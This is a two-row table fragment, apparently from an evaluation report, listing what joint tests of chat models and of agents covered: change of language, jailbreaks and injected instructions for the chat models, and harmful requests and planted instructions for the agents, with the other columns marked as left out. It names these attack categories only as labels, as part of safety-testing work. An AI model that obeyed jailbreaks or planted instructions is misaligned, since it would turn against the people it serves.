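| Joint test of chat models | Tested: change of language | Left out | Left out | Left out | Tested: jailbreaks and injected instructions |
| Joint test of agents | Tested: change of language | Left out | Left out | Left out | Tested: harmful requests and planted instructions |
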